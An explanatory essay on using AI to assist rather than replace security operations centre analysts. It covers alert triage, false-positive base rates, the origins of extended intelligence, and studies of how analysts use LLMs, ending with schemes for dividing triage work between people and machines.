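# Extended intelligence in security operations: AI that aids human analysts instead of replacing them

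## What security analysts do and what extended intelligence proposes

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Most of its work begins with an alert, an automatic notice that some activity matches a pattern associated with attacks. Analysts decide which alerts are real attacks, and even a team of nine can face tens of thousands of alerts a day. Extended intelligence is a design philosophy in which people and machines are seen as one system and artificial intelligence (AI) is built to add to human judgement. In a SOC, this means preferring AI that helps an analyst decide to AI that decides alone. Whether that preference is a good one depends partly on what analysts' decisions involve.

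### One alert, from detection rule to ticket

At a SOC in German-speaking Europe, a computer inside the network began scanning the ports of other machines. A port is a numbered channel through which a computer accepts connections, and intruders often try many of them to find a way in. The traffic matched a detection rule, a stored description of suspicious activity, and triggered 15 alerts based on 2,034 events logged over four hours. The alerts appeared in the security information and event management (SIEM) system, which collects and searches the organisation's logs and, at this SOC, also applies the detection rules. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) later gave twelve of the SOC's analysts this case and five others.

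The alerts contained only the source address, the destination addresses, a count of hits, and the fact that the firewall had let the traffic through. From these alone, an analyst might well suspect a break-in. The explanation was in the asset database, a separate tool that records what each device is for and who owns it. The source address belonged to a server running Nessus, a program that scans a company's own machines for weaknesses, and the scan was scheduled. So the verdict (the judgement that an alert is benign, uncertain or malicious) was benign. Normally the analyst then writes a ticket recording the alert, the evidence and the decision, and closes it. All twelve analysts got this case right. The researchers had graded it as trivial for someone with the context and as needing real analysis for someone without it.

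This first examination of an alert is called triage, and it usually takes more than one lookup. *LEGION* (2026) is a benchmark for AI agents, which are language models that work in steps and call tools such as a log search. It includes a 13-step procedure for a suspected account takeover, designed to follow a SOC's playbook (its written instructions for one type of alert). The procedure starts with the user's profile and then the user's security groups, which show how much an intruder with that account could reach. It then retrieves up to 200 sign-in records, from two days before the alert to two days after, and checks each internet address in them for its reputation, its location, whether it belongs to a VPN (a service that masks where a connection comes from), and whether any threat feed lists it. More generally, *Integrating Perception, Comprehension, and Projection for Alert Validation*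 (2026) explains that detection tools present alerts as isolated events, so the analyst has to work out what happened from system logs, network traces and audit records.

Many SOCs sort their analysts into tiers. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which tier 1 does triage, tier 2 investigates incidents, and tier 3 hunts for hidden threats and does forensics, the reconstruction of an attack from its traces. Tier 1 analysts handle most of the alerts, and either close each one or escalate it to a higher tier. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) treats that choice as the entire triage task.

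An escalated case can last weeks. In November 2021 an attacker entered a server at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), a research centre in Illinois, through a misconfigured database. Yang, Chen and colleagues reconstructed the events in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*. The attacker connected at 3:42 a.m., downloaded three files two minutes later, then used the server to scan at least 250 outside machines and make 1,069 login attempts, which set off 1,069 alerts. Analysts blocked access to the server, opened a ticket and confirmed that the download was malicious. On 23 December they were restoring an image of the server for forensics. Across the centre's successful attacks, the investigation after detection took 53 days on average.

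### Why most alerts are harmless

The NCSA data also provide a rare breakdown of a SOC's alerts. Yang and colleagues analysed 115.6 million network alerts from April 2018 to July 2022. The SOC had nine people and received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Even on the quietest day, if all nine had worked an eight-hour shift, each would have had to judge an alert about every eleven seconds. About 0.01 per cent of the alerts were connected with a successful attack. At least 27 per cent came from real attackers who failed, and 49 per cent were benign triggers, in which the rule correctly matched activity that had a legitimate reason, like the Nessus scan. These figures cover network alerts at one centre, whose network is unusually open because outside researchers need to use it. A company behind a strict firewall would probably see a different mix.

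In the broad sense, a false positive is any harmless event flagged as an attack. (A false negative is an attack passed as harmless.) In earlier interviews by Kokulu and colleagues, SOC staff did not regard false positives as a serious problem, though academics were sure they were. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) examined this disagreement through interviews with 21 practitioners from seven SOCs. The practitioners separated false alarms, which have no security event behind them, from benign triggers, such as a correct warning about an outdated version of Java that the organisation keeps because old systems need it. The broad sense of "false positive" covers both. Better detection can remove false alarms, but an AI aid can recognise a benign trigger only if someone has written down the relevant knowledge about the organisation.

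SOCs could write narrower rules, but they might then miss more attacks. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that rules matching a general characteristic of malicious behaviour, which rule writers believe will catch more attacks, cause significantly more work for analysts. So do rules that fail to distinguish successful attacks from unsuccessful ones. Some of the excess work therefore comes from poor design, and some from a deliberate effort to avoid missing any attacks.

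There is also a statistical reason, which careful rule writing cannot remove. Suppose an AI screens a million alerts, of which 100 come from attacks, the NCSA proportion. If it flags 99 per cent of the attack alerts and 1 per cent of the harmless ones, it will flag 99 attack alerts and 9,999 harmless alerts, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is right. In general, if b is the base rate (the share of all alerts that come from attacks), d the share of attack alerts flagged and f the share of harmless alerts flagged, then the share of flags that are right is db / (db + f(1 − b)). When b is tiny, most flags are wrong unless f is tiny too. Ndichu and colleagues credit Stefan Axelsson with formalising this "base-rate fallacy" for intrusion detection more than two decades ago, and they regard it as a main cause of alert fatigue today.

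Tired analysts cope by suppressing whole classes of alert, skimming by severity, or relying on the severity score that a tool supplies. Ndichu and colleagues warn that skilled attackers can exploit the resulting blind spots. The best-known failure is the 2013 breach of Target, the American retailer. A newly installed detection tool found the malware, and the company's SOC in Bangalore passed the alert to its SOC in Minneapolis, which ignored it. Alahmadi and colleagues report that the tool could have deleted the malicious file by itself, but security staff had switched that function off. The researchers add that most SOCs avoid automated decisions that might disrupt the business, because they have seen too many false positives to trust the tools. An advocate of automation can fairly reply that Target's caution did more harm than wrongly deleting a file would have.

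### Where the idea of extended intelligence comes from

The term comes from Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, who published the essay "Extended Intelligence" with Kevin Slavin in February 2016. Ito's doctoral dissertation, *The Practice of Change* (2018), reproduces its argument. The essay considers where intelligence lies before considering whether to build artificial minds or assist human ones. It argues that intelligence is "a fundamentally distributed phenomenon", which has always extended beyond any single mind into a network of many minds and tools. On this view, a new AI system joins a network that was already intelligent, and its designer should care about how it fits. Ito also lists a Media Lab project on how machines can bring analysis to people for evaluation without supplanting them, which is close to what a SOC would want from an aid.

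The essay offers little evidence. It says teams of people and computers dominate both the strongest human chess players and the best chess computers, but cites no tournament. Chess programs have also become much stronger since 2016, so the example is now weak evidence.

In a WIRED essay, *Forget about artificial intelligence, extended intelligence is the future*, Ito (2019) again argued for extended intelligence, this time against the belief that AI will supersede humanity. He urged readers to consider "the system that integrates humans and machines" instead of setting one against the other. Ito applied the idea to whole societies. In *Resisting Reduction*, Ito (2017) had proposed natural ecosystems, with their many interacting "currencies", as the model for how to approach AI. In 2018 the Media Lab and the standards body of IEEE, the engineers' association, founded a Council on Extended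 Intelligence. Its first plans were to explain the idea to policymakers, draft a data policy that would give people control over their digital identities, and devise a measure of prosperity based on human wellbeing and natural ecosystems. MIT News had described extended intelligence more narrowly in 2016, as machine learning that augments human capabilities.

That narrower reading goes back at least to Licklider (1960). *Man-Computer Symbiosis* proposed a partnership in which people set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers do the routine work that prepares the way for a decision. Licklider had recorded his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by finding data, converting it and plotting graphs. Once he had the graphs, the answer was often obvious in seconds. He admitted that one man observing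 himself was a poor sample, but triage looks much the same. In the study by Moosmann and colleagues, analysts often complained of missing information, but nearly all of it was in the logs or the asset database, and they had failed to find it in time. The three best participants searched several log fields and checked the SIEM against the asset database. Searching may be how they came to understand the alert, in which case an aid that searches for them could spare them tedious work but also leave them understanding the alert less well.

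Licklider also distinguished symbiosis from "humanly extended machines", his term for systems that designers had meant to automate fully but that left people with the functions that had proved infeasible to automate. A SOC where the AI handles everything it can and analysts do the rest would fit that description better than it fits symbiosis. He also thought the partnership would end, perhaps after 10 years or 500, because machines would probably come to outdo the human brain in most of its functions.

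In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach, understand and solve a complex problem. He treated a trained person and their artifacts, language and methodology as one system to be designed. In a SOC, the artifacts include the SIEM and any AI aid, the language includes alert categories and severity labels, and the playbooks contain the methodology. Training is the fourth component, so an organisation that installs a new tool without updating its training or playbooks has changed only one of the four.

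People in security seldom say "extended intelligence". They speak of "augmentation" or of "human-AI teaming", in which an analyst and an AI share a task and each can affect what the other does. The survey by Ndichu and colleagues applies both terms to handling an alert queue. Neither term involves human flourishing. The part of Ito's idea that still applies in this narrower setting is the advice to judge the people and tools together, not the AI by itself.

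That advice does not settle who should decide on each alert. A SOC that let AI close every tier 1 ticket would still be a network of people and machines, because humans would write the rules and handle the incidents. Further arguments are needed to show that the analyst should keep the decision.

### Three claims that need different evidence

There are three arguments for keeping human analysts involved, and they are easy to confuse: that analysts and AI perform better together, that a person should be answerable for the decision, and that human skill is worth keeping. In a survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 18 of 20 SOC practitioners agreed that having a human in the loop is important for detecting and first analysing possible security events. But the statement they agreed with also included the claim that automated systems cannot do this work alone. Respondents who thought the systems could,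 but still wanted a person to be responsible, had no way to say so. The survey also predates current AI agents, so its answers about what machines cannot do are out of date.

The performance claim is the easiest to test. Researchers need to compare the analyst alone, the AI alone and the two together on a set of alerts whose correct classifications are known. Many studies could omit the AI-alone condition and still report a gain, but they would show only that the AI helps the analyst, not that the analyst adds anything to the AI. The result can also change with the next model, as Licklider expected.

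The alternative to extended intelligence is full automation, in which the AI decides and acts without a human approving each case. NCSA has used a simple form of full automation since 2020. A device called a Black Hole Router responds to some alerts in real time, for instance by blocking the addresses involved, and nobody approves the individual block. Whether a system is fully automated depends more on how it is used than on the software. *CORTEX* (2025) describes a group of AI agents that collect evidence from the SIEM and other tools, reach a verdict and write a report. As a precaution, they treat an alert as actionable if any line of investigation points to escalation. A SOC that closes tickets on that verdict without anyone reading the report has fully automated triage, but the same agents are an aid if an analyst reads the report and decides. Many arrangements lie between the two.

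The answerability claim is that when a SOC dismisses an alert and a breach follows, some person should be able to explain the decision and bear responsibility for it. Accuracy figures cannot settle this claim, so the case for it has to come from law, contracts and what customers may fairly expect. It might hold even where AI alone makes fewer mistakes. But it rests on one factual assumption, that the analyst who made the decision knows the reasons for it. Moosmann and colleagues tested this without any AI involved. Their twelve analysts made 72 decisions and got 60 right, but correctly explained only 22 of those 60. In one case, where a firewall rule for software developers had triggered the alerts, eleven analysts reached the right verdict but only one could explain it. The analysts all worked at a single SOC and had about five minutes per case, and more time might have produced better explanations.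 Even so, it would be rash to assume that the analyst named on a ticket can explain the decision.

An AI aid could widen that gap through over-reliance, which means accepting wrong output from an aid when the analyst could have caught the error. For example, an aid might mark a suspicious sign-in as benign because the user often travels, while the sign-in log shows the same account active in two countries within ten minutes. An analyst who closes the ticket without opening the log has over-relied on the aid. A main cause is automation bias, the tendency to favour automated output over contrary evidence. The opposite error is under-reliance, which means rejecting output that is right, as happened with the ignored alert at Target.

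The skill claim concerns the long run. Analysts' abilities may be worth keeping even if AI does the daily work well, because somebody has to check the AI, take over when it is unavailable, and deal with attacks unlike any it has processed. Licklider already counted handling very improbable situations among the human operator's most important functions, because many small probabilities can add up to a large one. To test the skill claim, researchers would have to follow analysts for months, measure how well they work without the AI, and show that any lost ability is one the SOC still needs.

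Deskilling is the loss of an ability, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the work that would build or maintain it. A new analyst whose aid has always consulted the asset database may never learn to check the purpose of a machine that is scanning the network. If the database is out of date and an intruder scans from the old Nessus server's address, the aid will report a routine scan and the analyst may not question it. Engelbart counts training as part of the system, so on his account the analyst's missing habit is as much a defect in the system as the outdated database.

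## Finding out what analysts use AI for

A team that wants to build an AI aid should first find out what its analysts already do with AI. Many analysts use a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on text and can answer questions and draft prose or code. The questions they ask it show where they need help. Researchers have studied this use through one company's logs, interviews and internet forums, and in all three they found that analysts commonly use LLMs for explanations and writing. It is much less clear whether analysts want AI to judge alerts for them. The most detailed study concluded that they do not, but its set-up gave them little chance to try using AI this way.

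### Ten months of questions to GPT-4

In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts, 24 of them tier 1, worked at eSentire, a company that monitors its clients' systems for attacks around the clock. They volunteered after an announcement on the company's Slack. They could use the model, a June 2023 version of GPT-4, through a separate web page for any work task, or ignore it.

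Three researchers gave each query three labels: its wording with the details removed ("what does [x] do"), its subject (such as a command or a file) and the task behind it. To check that they labelled consistently, all three labelled the same 310 queries separately and calculated Fleiss' kappa. This is (p − e) / (1 − e), where p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance, so perfect agreement gives 1. Kappa was 0.90 for wording, 0.82 for subject and 0.79 for task. The researchers then divided up the remaining queries and checked one another's labels.

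The largest group of queries, 31 per cent, concerned commands. In most of these, an analyst pasted in a command and asked what it did. Intruders often work through the operating system's own commands, which monitoring tools record, and a long command can be hard to read even for an experienced analyst. Another 22 per cent were requests for help with text, often phrased as "make this better", and 11 per cent concerned code, scripts and search patterns. The rest covered software tools, suspicious files, types of attack and many other topics. Only 34 queries, about 1 per cent, fell into the category for alerts and logs.

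The exchanges were short. Some 41 per cent of queries stood alone, and the others formed 532 conversations, more than half of which had two queries. If single queries count as exchanges, more than nine in ten had three queries or fewer. The median two-query conversation lasted two minutes. The most common pair was one question about a command followed by another, which suggests that analysts consulted the model in the middle of an investigation, much as they might consult a manual.

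Use was also very uneven. Singh and colleagues classed 34 of the 45 analysts as light users and ten as moderate, while one analyst sent about 600 queries. Thirteen people stopped after a month or two. Most showed no sign of frustration, but one left after two wrong answers in a row and another after the model refused a request. Total use still rose from fewer than ten queries a day in the summer of 2023 to more than 30 in early 2024, and grew most among 11 analysts. The two leading tasks, commands and text, kept their ranks when the researchers left out the heaviest users. But the logs contain little about what the other 34 analysts needed, or why most of them seldom came back.

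The researchers also report that 93 per cent of the queries matched at least one item in the NICE Framework, an American catalogue of cybersecurity tasks, knowledge and skills. This figure means less than it seems to, because the catalogue includes effective communication. Even a request to polish an email counts as a match, and almost any question an analyst asks at work probably would too.

### Did the analysts keep the decision for themselves?

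About 4 per cent of the queries asked outright for a verdict, for example "is it malicious". Among queries about commands, the share was 3 per cent, and those requests came from only seven analysts. Singh and colleagues conclude that most analysts prefer evidence to verdicts and want to keep the authority to decide. They recommend that investigation aids show the evidence by default and leave out labels such as "malicious".

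Even without text-editing requests and small talk, verdict requests would make up less than 6 per cent of the rest, so the volume of text editing does not explain their low share. Analysts seldom asked for verdicts, but this may not be because they prefer to decide for themselves. GPT-4 had no access to the internet or to any of eSentire's security systems, and company policy barred analysts from entering confidential data, including anything under legal or contractual protection. Because eSentire handles other organisations' alerts, that policy presumably ruled out much of what an analyst would need to describe a case.

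In the Nessus server example, GPT-4 could have given an analyst a good explanation of port scans. But it could not have looked up the source address in the asset database, so it could not have found out that the scan was routine. An analyst who understood this would not have asked for a verdict, even if they would have welcomed a reliable one. The 4 per cent may therefore reflect how well analysts understood the tool's limits.

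The researchers labelled 25 of 948 command queries as threat analysis. Of the 61 queries on email security, 13 asked for a threat assessment of an email rule, which is an instruction that makes a mailbox forward or delete messages automatically. A rule that quietly deletes incoming mail is suspicious in itself, whereas whether a command is harmful may depend on who ran it. Perhaps analysts asked for a judgement more readily when the query gave the model enough information to make one. But with only 13 queries, one or two people could have produced the whole difference.

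The researchers also did not code the model's answers, partly because they wanted to study the analysts rather than grade GPT-4. But they looked at the answers to command queries and found that many pointed out suspicious behaviour, described the risks and recommended next steps. An analyst who asked only what a command did could therefore receive something close to a verdict, which a count of questions does not show. The count also does not show what the analyst did afterwards, and the study did not measure how the investigations turned out.

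A query is also different from a case. Suppose an analyst asks about four commands from one alert and then asks whether the whole sequence is malicious. Only one of the five queries is for a verdict, even though the analyst sought a verdict on the only alert.

The study still supports a narrower, useful finding that analysts given a chatbot with no view of the case mostly used it to understand technical material and to write. Singh and colleagues sensibly suggest putting such explanations inside the tools where analysts already work. They also say that the apparent preference for evidence needs more study, which is certainly true now that agents can search the logs. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes one such agent, a companion the team built at a university SOC. It drafted a verdict on each ticket whether or not the analyst had asked for one.

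### What practitioners say in interviews

Interviewers can ask about tools that do not exist yet and about why people avoid the ones that do. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026 for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. Only seven were analysts. The others were nine security engineers, who build and maintain the tools; six people who ran a SOC or headed security for their organisation; and three red teamers, who attack their own side's systems to find weaknesses. All 25 had experience with LLMs, and 19 were in the EU.

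Each participant listed possible uses of LLMs on an online whiteboard and placed them on a grid by impact and feasibility. Participants then drew an ideal workflow for one use and argued against their own design. Finally, they rated five risks that the researchers had chosen. For every claim, the researchers noted whether the participant was describing something they had done or only imagined. However, the published tables list a use as grounded in practice even if only one person had experience with it, so they cannot show how common a use is.

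The interviews produced a list of 15 uses for AI. Writing incident reports and summarising threat intelligence (published information about attackers and their methods) ranked high on both impact and feasibility. One SOC was testing LLM-written reports when interviewed and later told the researchers it had put them into production. Participants thought that having an LLM watch the logs and raise alerts itself was far less feasible. They objected that an alarm should not depend on chance, and that a SOC generates far too much data to feed into a model.

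Incident analysis came out as high in impact but low in feasibility. Triage belongs to that category, but participants considered an LLM triage tool both feasible and valuable, especially if it could draw on the SOC's past cases. None reported having a tool that did this. A majority clearly preferred a triage tool that assists analysts to one that automates the work. Unlike the eSentire queries, this is direct evidence of a preference, but most participants did not work as analysts.

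Their main complaint about LLMs was missing context. One SOC manager's LLM kept flagging the nightly backups as suspicious, because large encrypted transfers at night look just like data theft. The backups were a benign trigger, like the Nessus scan. About half of the participants blamed such errors on the SOC's failure to give the model the right data, rather than on the model itself. Thurner and colleagues caution that the participants are experts on SOCs, not LLMs, and may have misjudged the cause. The researchers also expect the organisational problems to outlast the limits of current models. That seems right, because newer models may already have overcome some of the limits people saw in 2025, but they still have no access to a backup schedule that nobody has written down.

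Most participants preferred AI that assists analysts, but they disagreed most sharply about letting an LLM respond to an attack. One analyst considered automated actions too risky. Another thought delay was the greater danger and said of an account locked by mistake, "it's not a big deal, the admin can unlock it the next day." The security chiefs said the volume of alerts left them no choice but to automate. One of them, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, had already deployed an LLM to handle parts of incident response, including triage of "impossible traveller" alerts, which flag an account that signs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time.

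### Why over-reliance worried them more than hallucination

In almost every interview by Thurner and colleagues, participants gave over-reliance the highest risk rating, although the best-known fault of LLMs is hallucination, in which a model produces false information as if it were true. They reasoned that a false statement does the most damage when nobody checks it, because an attack may then pass as harmless. One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." Over-reliance was on the researchers' list of risks, which may have made it more prominent in participants' minds, but participants also had their own accounts of how it develops. A SOC manager described people who find that the tool works, skip one review because skipping is easier, and then skip more until the LLM is making decisions that nobody noticed handing over. A few participants admitted that they did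 not always check the output themselves.

Most participants wanted LLMs to err on the side of false positives and leave the final check to a person. This would guard against missed attacks but give analysts more alerts to check. At the NCSA, flagging one more harmless alert in every hundred would add roughly 240 to 1,340 flags a day for nine people. Participants named fatigue and time pressure among the causes of over-reliance, and tired people check less carefully, so a cautious model could cause the careless checking it was meant to compensate for.

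These worries did not stop adoption. Many participants cited competitive pressure and the need to keep up with attackers who also use AI. "There's no turning back now," one engineer said. Adoption of safeguards lagged behind. Retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model before it answers, came up in almost every interview, but only one participant reported using it. Almost all agreed that running models on their own hardware would prevent data leaks, but 19 of the 25 used commercial cloud models in their SOC. One security chief said that employees forwarded company data to their private email to paste it into ChatGPT, activity that would not appear in a log of the approved tool.

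Yong Wong and colleagues also interviewed 28 cybersecurity professionals in 26 organisations for *The Impact of Emerging AI Practices on the Cybersecurity Workforce* (2026). Banstola and colleagues cite this paper and an analysis of Reddit posts as evidence of substantial LLM use and of concerns about reliability, the work of checking outputs, data leakage and organisational guidance. Thurner and colleagues heard many of the same concerns, so these are probably not limited to the 17 organisations in their study.

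### What practitioners write on Reddit

People in an interview know that a researcher is listening, and those who volunteer for a study on LLMs may like LLMs more than most. Forum posts avoid the first problem but not the second. In *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 892 posts from three security forums on Reddit, written between December 2022 and September 2025. They found 1,310 threads by keyword, used an LLM to pick out the relevant ones, then checked its selection and coded the posts by hand. According to the preprint, three quarters of the posts date from the final year, so most are more recent than the eSentire logs.

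The most useful result is the difference between the uses that people discuss and those that they have adopted.

| Use of LLMs | Share of posts that mention any use | Share of posts that describe an adopted use |
|---|---|---|
| Triage and incident response | 43% | 18% |
| Scripts and search queries | 27% | 28% |
| Reports and documentation | 26% | 26% |
| Threat analysis | 17% | 6% |

Discussion focuses mostly on triage, but analysts use AI more for scripts and reports. Nath and colleagues suggest that people adopt LLMs mostly for tasks they control and can check easily. A simpler explanation may account for part of the gap. An analyst can ask ChatGPT for a script without anyone's help, whereas a triage tool needs a budget, a contract and access to the organisation's logs.

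The posts about particular products fit this explanation. Of the 200 posts that reported active use, 103 mentioned general-purpose LLMs such as ChatGPT and 37 mentioned tools made for security. But of the 123 posts from people who were curious about LLM tools or evaluating them, 58 mentioned security tools and 28 mentioned general-purpose ones. Several of these posts came from SOC managers asking whether products sold as "AI SOC analysts" worked. So the small share of adopted uses that involve triage may partly reflect slow purchasing, just as the small share of verdict requests at eSentire may reflect a model that had no access to the evidence. Neither figure reliably predicts what analysts would do with a triage tool that worked.

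Nevertheless, 41 of the 47 posts that took a view on letting LLMs act alone were negative, as were 55 of the 58 on reliability. One poster's team spent nearly four times as much effort correcting its LLM as dealing with incidents. Only five posts described fully autonomous handling of routine work. In one, a security chief had a system that could isolate computers and disable suspicious accounts by itself.

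But five is probably too low a count of full automation. Another poster's team had an LLM assess noisy, low-impact alerts and passed only the outliers to a person. Nath and colleagues discuss this case under triage with a human in the loop, but nobody approves the dismissal of the other alerts, so the LLM decides those alone. A third poster praised tools that reduced half a million alerts and events a month to between one and three relevant alerts a day. Probably nobody reviews the rest. People who say they would never let AI act by itself may be thinking of locking accounts and isolating servers. They may not count dismissing an alert as an action, even though a wrong dismissal can let an attack go unnoticed.

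Nath and colleagues could not verify who the posters were or where they worked. They also note that Reddit users tend to be more interested in new technology than practitioners in general, so the posts may overstate the profession's familiarity with these tools. The posts show a clear trend towards use, with 58 per cent of those about adoption describing active use in the last period, up from 27 per cent in the period before. The earlier figure comes from only 26 posts, so the size of the rise is uncertain.

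### What logs, interviews and posts can each show

The three main studies counted different things: queries at eSentire, people in the interviews, and posts on Reddit. Their figures of "four per cent of queries", "a majority of participants" and "five posts" therefore cannot be compared directly or treated as measurements of the same attitude to automation.

Logs are the best evidence of what analysts did. Analysts may not remember that they asked about commands more than anything else, and they are unlikely to volunteer in an interview that they mostly use AI to polish their emails. Motives are harder to infer from logs. Singh and colleagues could see that thirteen analysts stopped early but could only guess why for most of them, so they recommend interviews. A log also records only what the tool allowed, so a task the tool could not do looks the same as a task nobody wanted done.

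An interviewer can separate those two cases by asking. The backup example is valuable because a designer can learn from it which piece of knowledge was missing and what went wrong without it. Interviews are a much weaker way to learn how carefully people check an AI's output. Thurner and colleagues warn that participants may have overstated this, and few professionals would want to tell a researcher that they close tickets unread. To find out, a SOC would need records of whether analysts opened the evidence before they accepted the AI's answer.

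Forum posts are useful mainly because they cover a wide range of cases. A study of one company would probably have missed the security chief whose system disables accounts, and a sample of 25 might have too. Posts also include complaints about products, which a vendor's case study would leave out. But a post can come from a student or a salesperson, and nobody can check the story against the poster's tickets.

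All three studies drew on people who had chosen to use or discuss LLMs, and none measured the accuracy of the analysts' verdicts. The findings can help a team decide what to build, but they don't show whether the resulting tool will improve the team's decisions.

### What to log before building anything

A team can fill some of these gaps for its own SOC with a few weeks of records. It should start with ordinary triage done without AI. The ticketing system will normally record when a ticket closes, but it may not record when the analyst began work. Recording the start time takes almost no effort, and it is impossible to recover later. No system at the university SOC recorded it, so Banstola and colleagues had to compare their measured times with analysts' own estimates of how long manual work took.

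The team should also record which systems the analyst consulted, in what order, and which fact settled the case. If these records showed that information in the asset database settles a third of all benign alerts, the obvious first project would be to display the asset entry beside each alert, which doesn't require an LLM. Several of the Reddit posters similarly said that ordinary automation already does many SOC tasks well and more cheaply.

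If analysts already use an LLM, the log should contain:

- the full prompt and the full answer, with the model's version, since an answer can include a verdict that the analyst did not request;
- the ticket number, so that the team can count by alert and compare the AI's answer with the verdict that the analyst filed;
- any tool calls that the AI made, which show what evidence it had when it answered;
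- any later correction to the verdict, for instance when a customer reports that a "benign" sign-in was an intruder;
- the tickets on which the analyst did not use AI, because a log of AI use alone cannot show which alerts people prefer to handle themselves.

For a sample of tickets, it is worth asking analysts to mark the alert as benign, uncertain or malicious before they consult the AI. Otherwise, when the analyst and the AI agree, the team can't tell whether the analyst had already reached that view or adopted the AI's. This extra step may make analysts think harder than usual, so the sample should be small and the team should not treat it as representative of normal work.

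A team then has to read and label the queries. It could reuse the task labels from the codebook Singh and colleagues published, and add labels for whether the answer contained a verdict and whether the analyst followed it. Two people should code the same few hundred queries and compare their results before they trust either set. The task label matters most to a designer, but it had the lowest kappa scores at eSentire, probably because it requires guessing what the analyst was trying to do.

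Restrictions on the approved tool also affect what its log shows. If policy bars confidential data, the log will be full of general questions, and analysts may be doing some of their real casework through private accounts. An anonymous survey about outside tools would help to reveal this, as would a record of the requests that the approved tool refused. To learn whether analysts would delegate triage, a team has to give at least some of them a tool that is approved to process alerts.

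Finally, these logs record moments when analysts are unsure of themselves. The eSentire analysts consented to anonymous logging, and at the university SOC the researchers did not share the logs with managers. Without protections like these, a new analyst may hesitate to ask what a common command does, and the logs would then underreport the need that came up most often at eSentire.

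## Dividing the work between analyst and machine

From its records of ordinary triage, a team can see which steps its analysts take, how long each one lasts and which fact usually settles the case. It can then decide which steps to give to a machine. This is easier for one type of alert at a time, because a good division of work for phishing emails may be a bad one for suspicious logins. A workable procedure is to:

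1. List everything that happens between the alert and the closed ticket, including informal steps such as phoning a colleague.
2. Sort the steps into gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting.
3. Check whether the machine can read every fact that each step needs.
4. Estimate what an error at each step would cost, and what it would cost to have an analyst check.
5. Leave out the analyst's check only where it would cost more than the errors it would catch.
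6. Revisit the division whenever the attacks, the model or the organisation's own systems change.

Comparing those costs is the hard part, especially for the decision to close an alert.

### Four stages, each with its own level of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) proposed the four categories for automation in general. It calls them information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. Each can be anything from fully manual to fully automatic, and the level can differ between stages of the same system. A SOC could let a machine fetch all the evidence, do most of the analysis and carry out the response, but leave the decision to an analyst. A team that asks only whether to "automate triage" is likely to overlook such combinations.

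Parasuraman and colleagues would judge a design first by how it affects the performance of the people who work with it, and then by the reliability of the automation and the consequences of its errors. They put human performance first because automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and can create new coordination tasks. For example, if a machine gathers the evidence, the analyst no longer has to search the logs but must know which logs the machine searched and whether any search failed.

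Researchers disagree about how well such models predict performance. Jamieson and Skraaning report that human-factors models have been of little use in predicting how well people perform in complex process control. They also agree with Kaber that models based on human information processing may not describe what operators of complex systems do. Triage probably doesn't fit these models neatly, since an analyst who notices an odd log entry goes back to gathering information and may have half decided before the search is over. The four stages are still a good checklist for designers, but a division of work that looks sensible on paper may not produce good decisions.

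### A phishing alert and a suspicious login

Suppose an accounts clerk reports an email with a link to an unpaid invoice. The same morning, the SIEM raises an alert because a finance manager's account has signed in from a country where she has never worked. One reasonable division of the work would be:

| Stage | Reported email | Suspicious login |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Automatic: the machine fetches the sender's history, the link's destination, and the names of everyone who received the email or clicked | Automatic: the machine fetches recent sign-ins, the device used and the reputation of the internet address |
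| Analysing | Mostly automatic: the machine opens the link on an isolated computer and compares the email with known campaigns | Mostly automatic: the machine compares the sign-in with the manager's habits and works out whether she could have travelled that far |
| Deciding | Shared: the machine closes reports about the company's own newsletters, and an analyst decides the rest | Manual: the machine proposes a verdict, and an analyst decides after contacting the manager |
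| Acting | Automatic after approval: the machine moves every copy of the email to quarantine | Split: the machine ends the session at once, and only an analyst can disable the account |

The two cases differ most at the deciding stage. Most of the evidence needed to judge the email is in the email and its link, but judging the login depends on whether the manager is abroad, which may not be in any log. A wrong action could also do more harm in the login case. An analyst can restore quarantined emails, and ending a session only makes the manager sign in again, but disabling her account could stop her from approving the month's salaries.

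### Two schemes designed for SOCs

Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues (2025) divided SOC work much more finely in *Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration For Augmented Cybersecurity Operations*, listing 29 functions that range from choosing data sources to sharing intelligence about attackers. They classified each function by the thinking it takes (fast, slow or none), the attention it needs (high, low or none) and the coordination it requires (one analyst working alone, several SOC staff agreeing, or the SOC working with the rest of the business).

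Functions that one analyst can do with fast thinking and little attention are the strongest candidates for automation. Examples are extracting data, triggering the rules that link related events, and executing "cyber actions", which would include disconnecting a computer. Very few of the 29 functions meet all three conditions. Yaich and colleagues think that querying the logs needs better interfaces more than autonomy. Planning a response takes slow thinking by several people, and managing a crisis involves people outside the SOC.

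They then define four kinds of agent. An Assistant only advises, an Auto-Pilot runs predefined actions, a Companion reasons alongside the analyst, and an Operator decides and acts within set limits. They add a thirtieth function, supervising the agents. Any estimate of the hours automation will save should subtract the time this takes, because somebody has to tune the agents and challenge their mistakes.

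The scheme sorts functions by mental effort, which is a poor guide to how much harm an error can do. Disconnecting a server takes one click, but it can halt a factory. Yaich and colleagues give "simple alert dismissal" as an example of a task for a single analyst, but a wrong dismissal can let an intruder stay for weeks.

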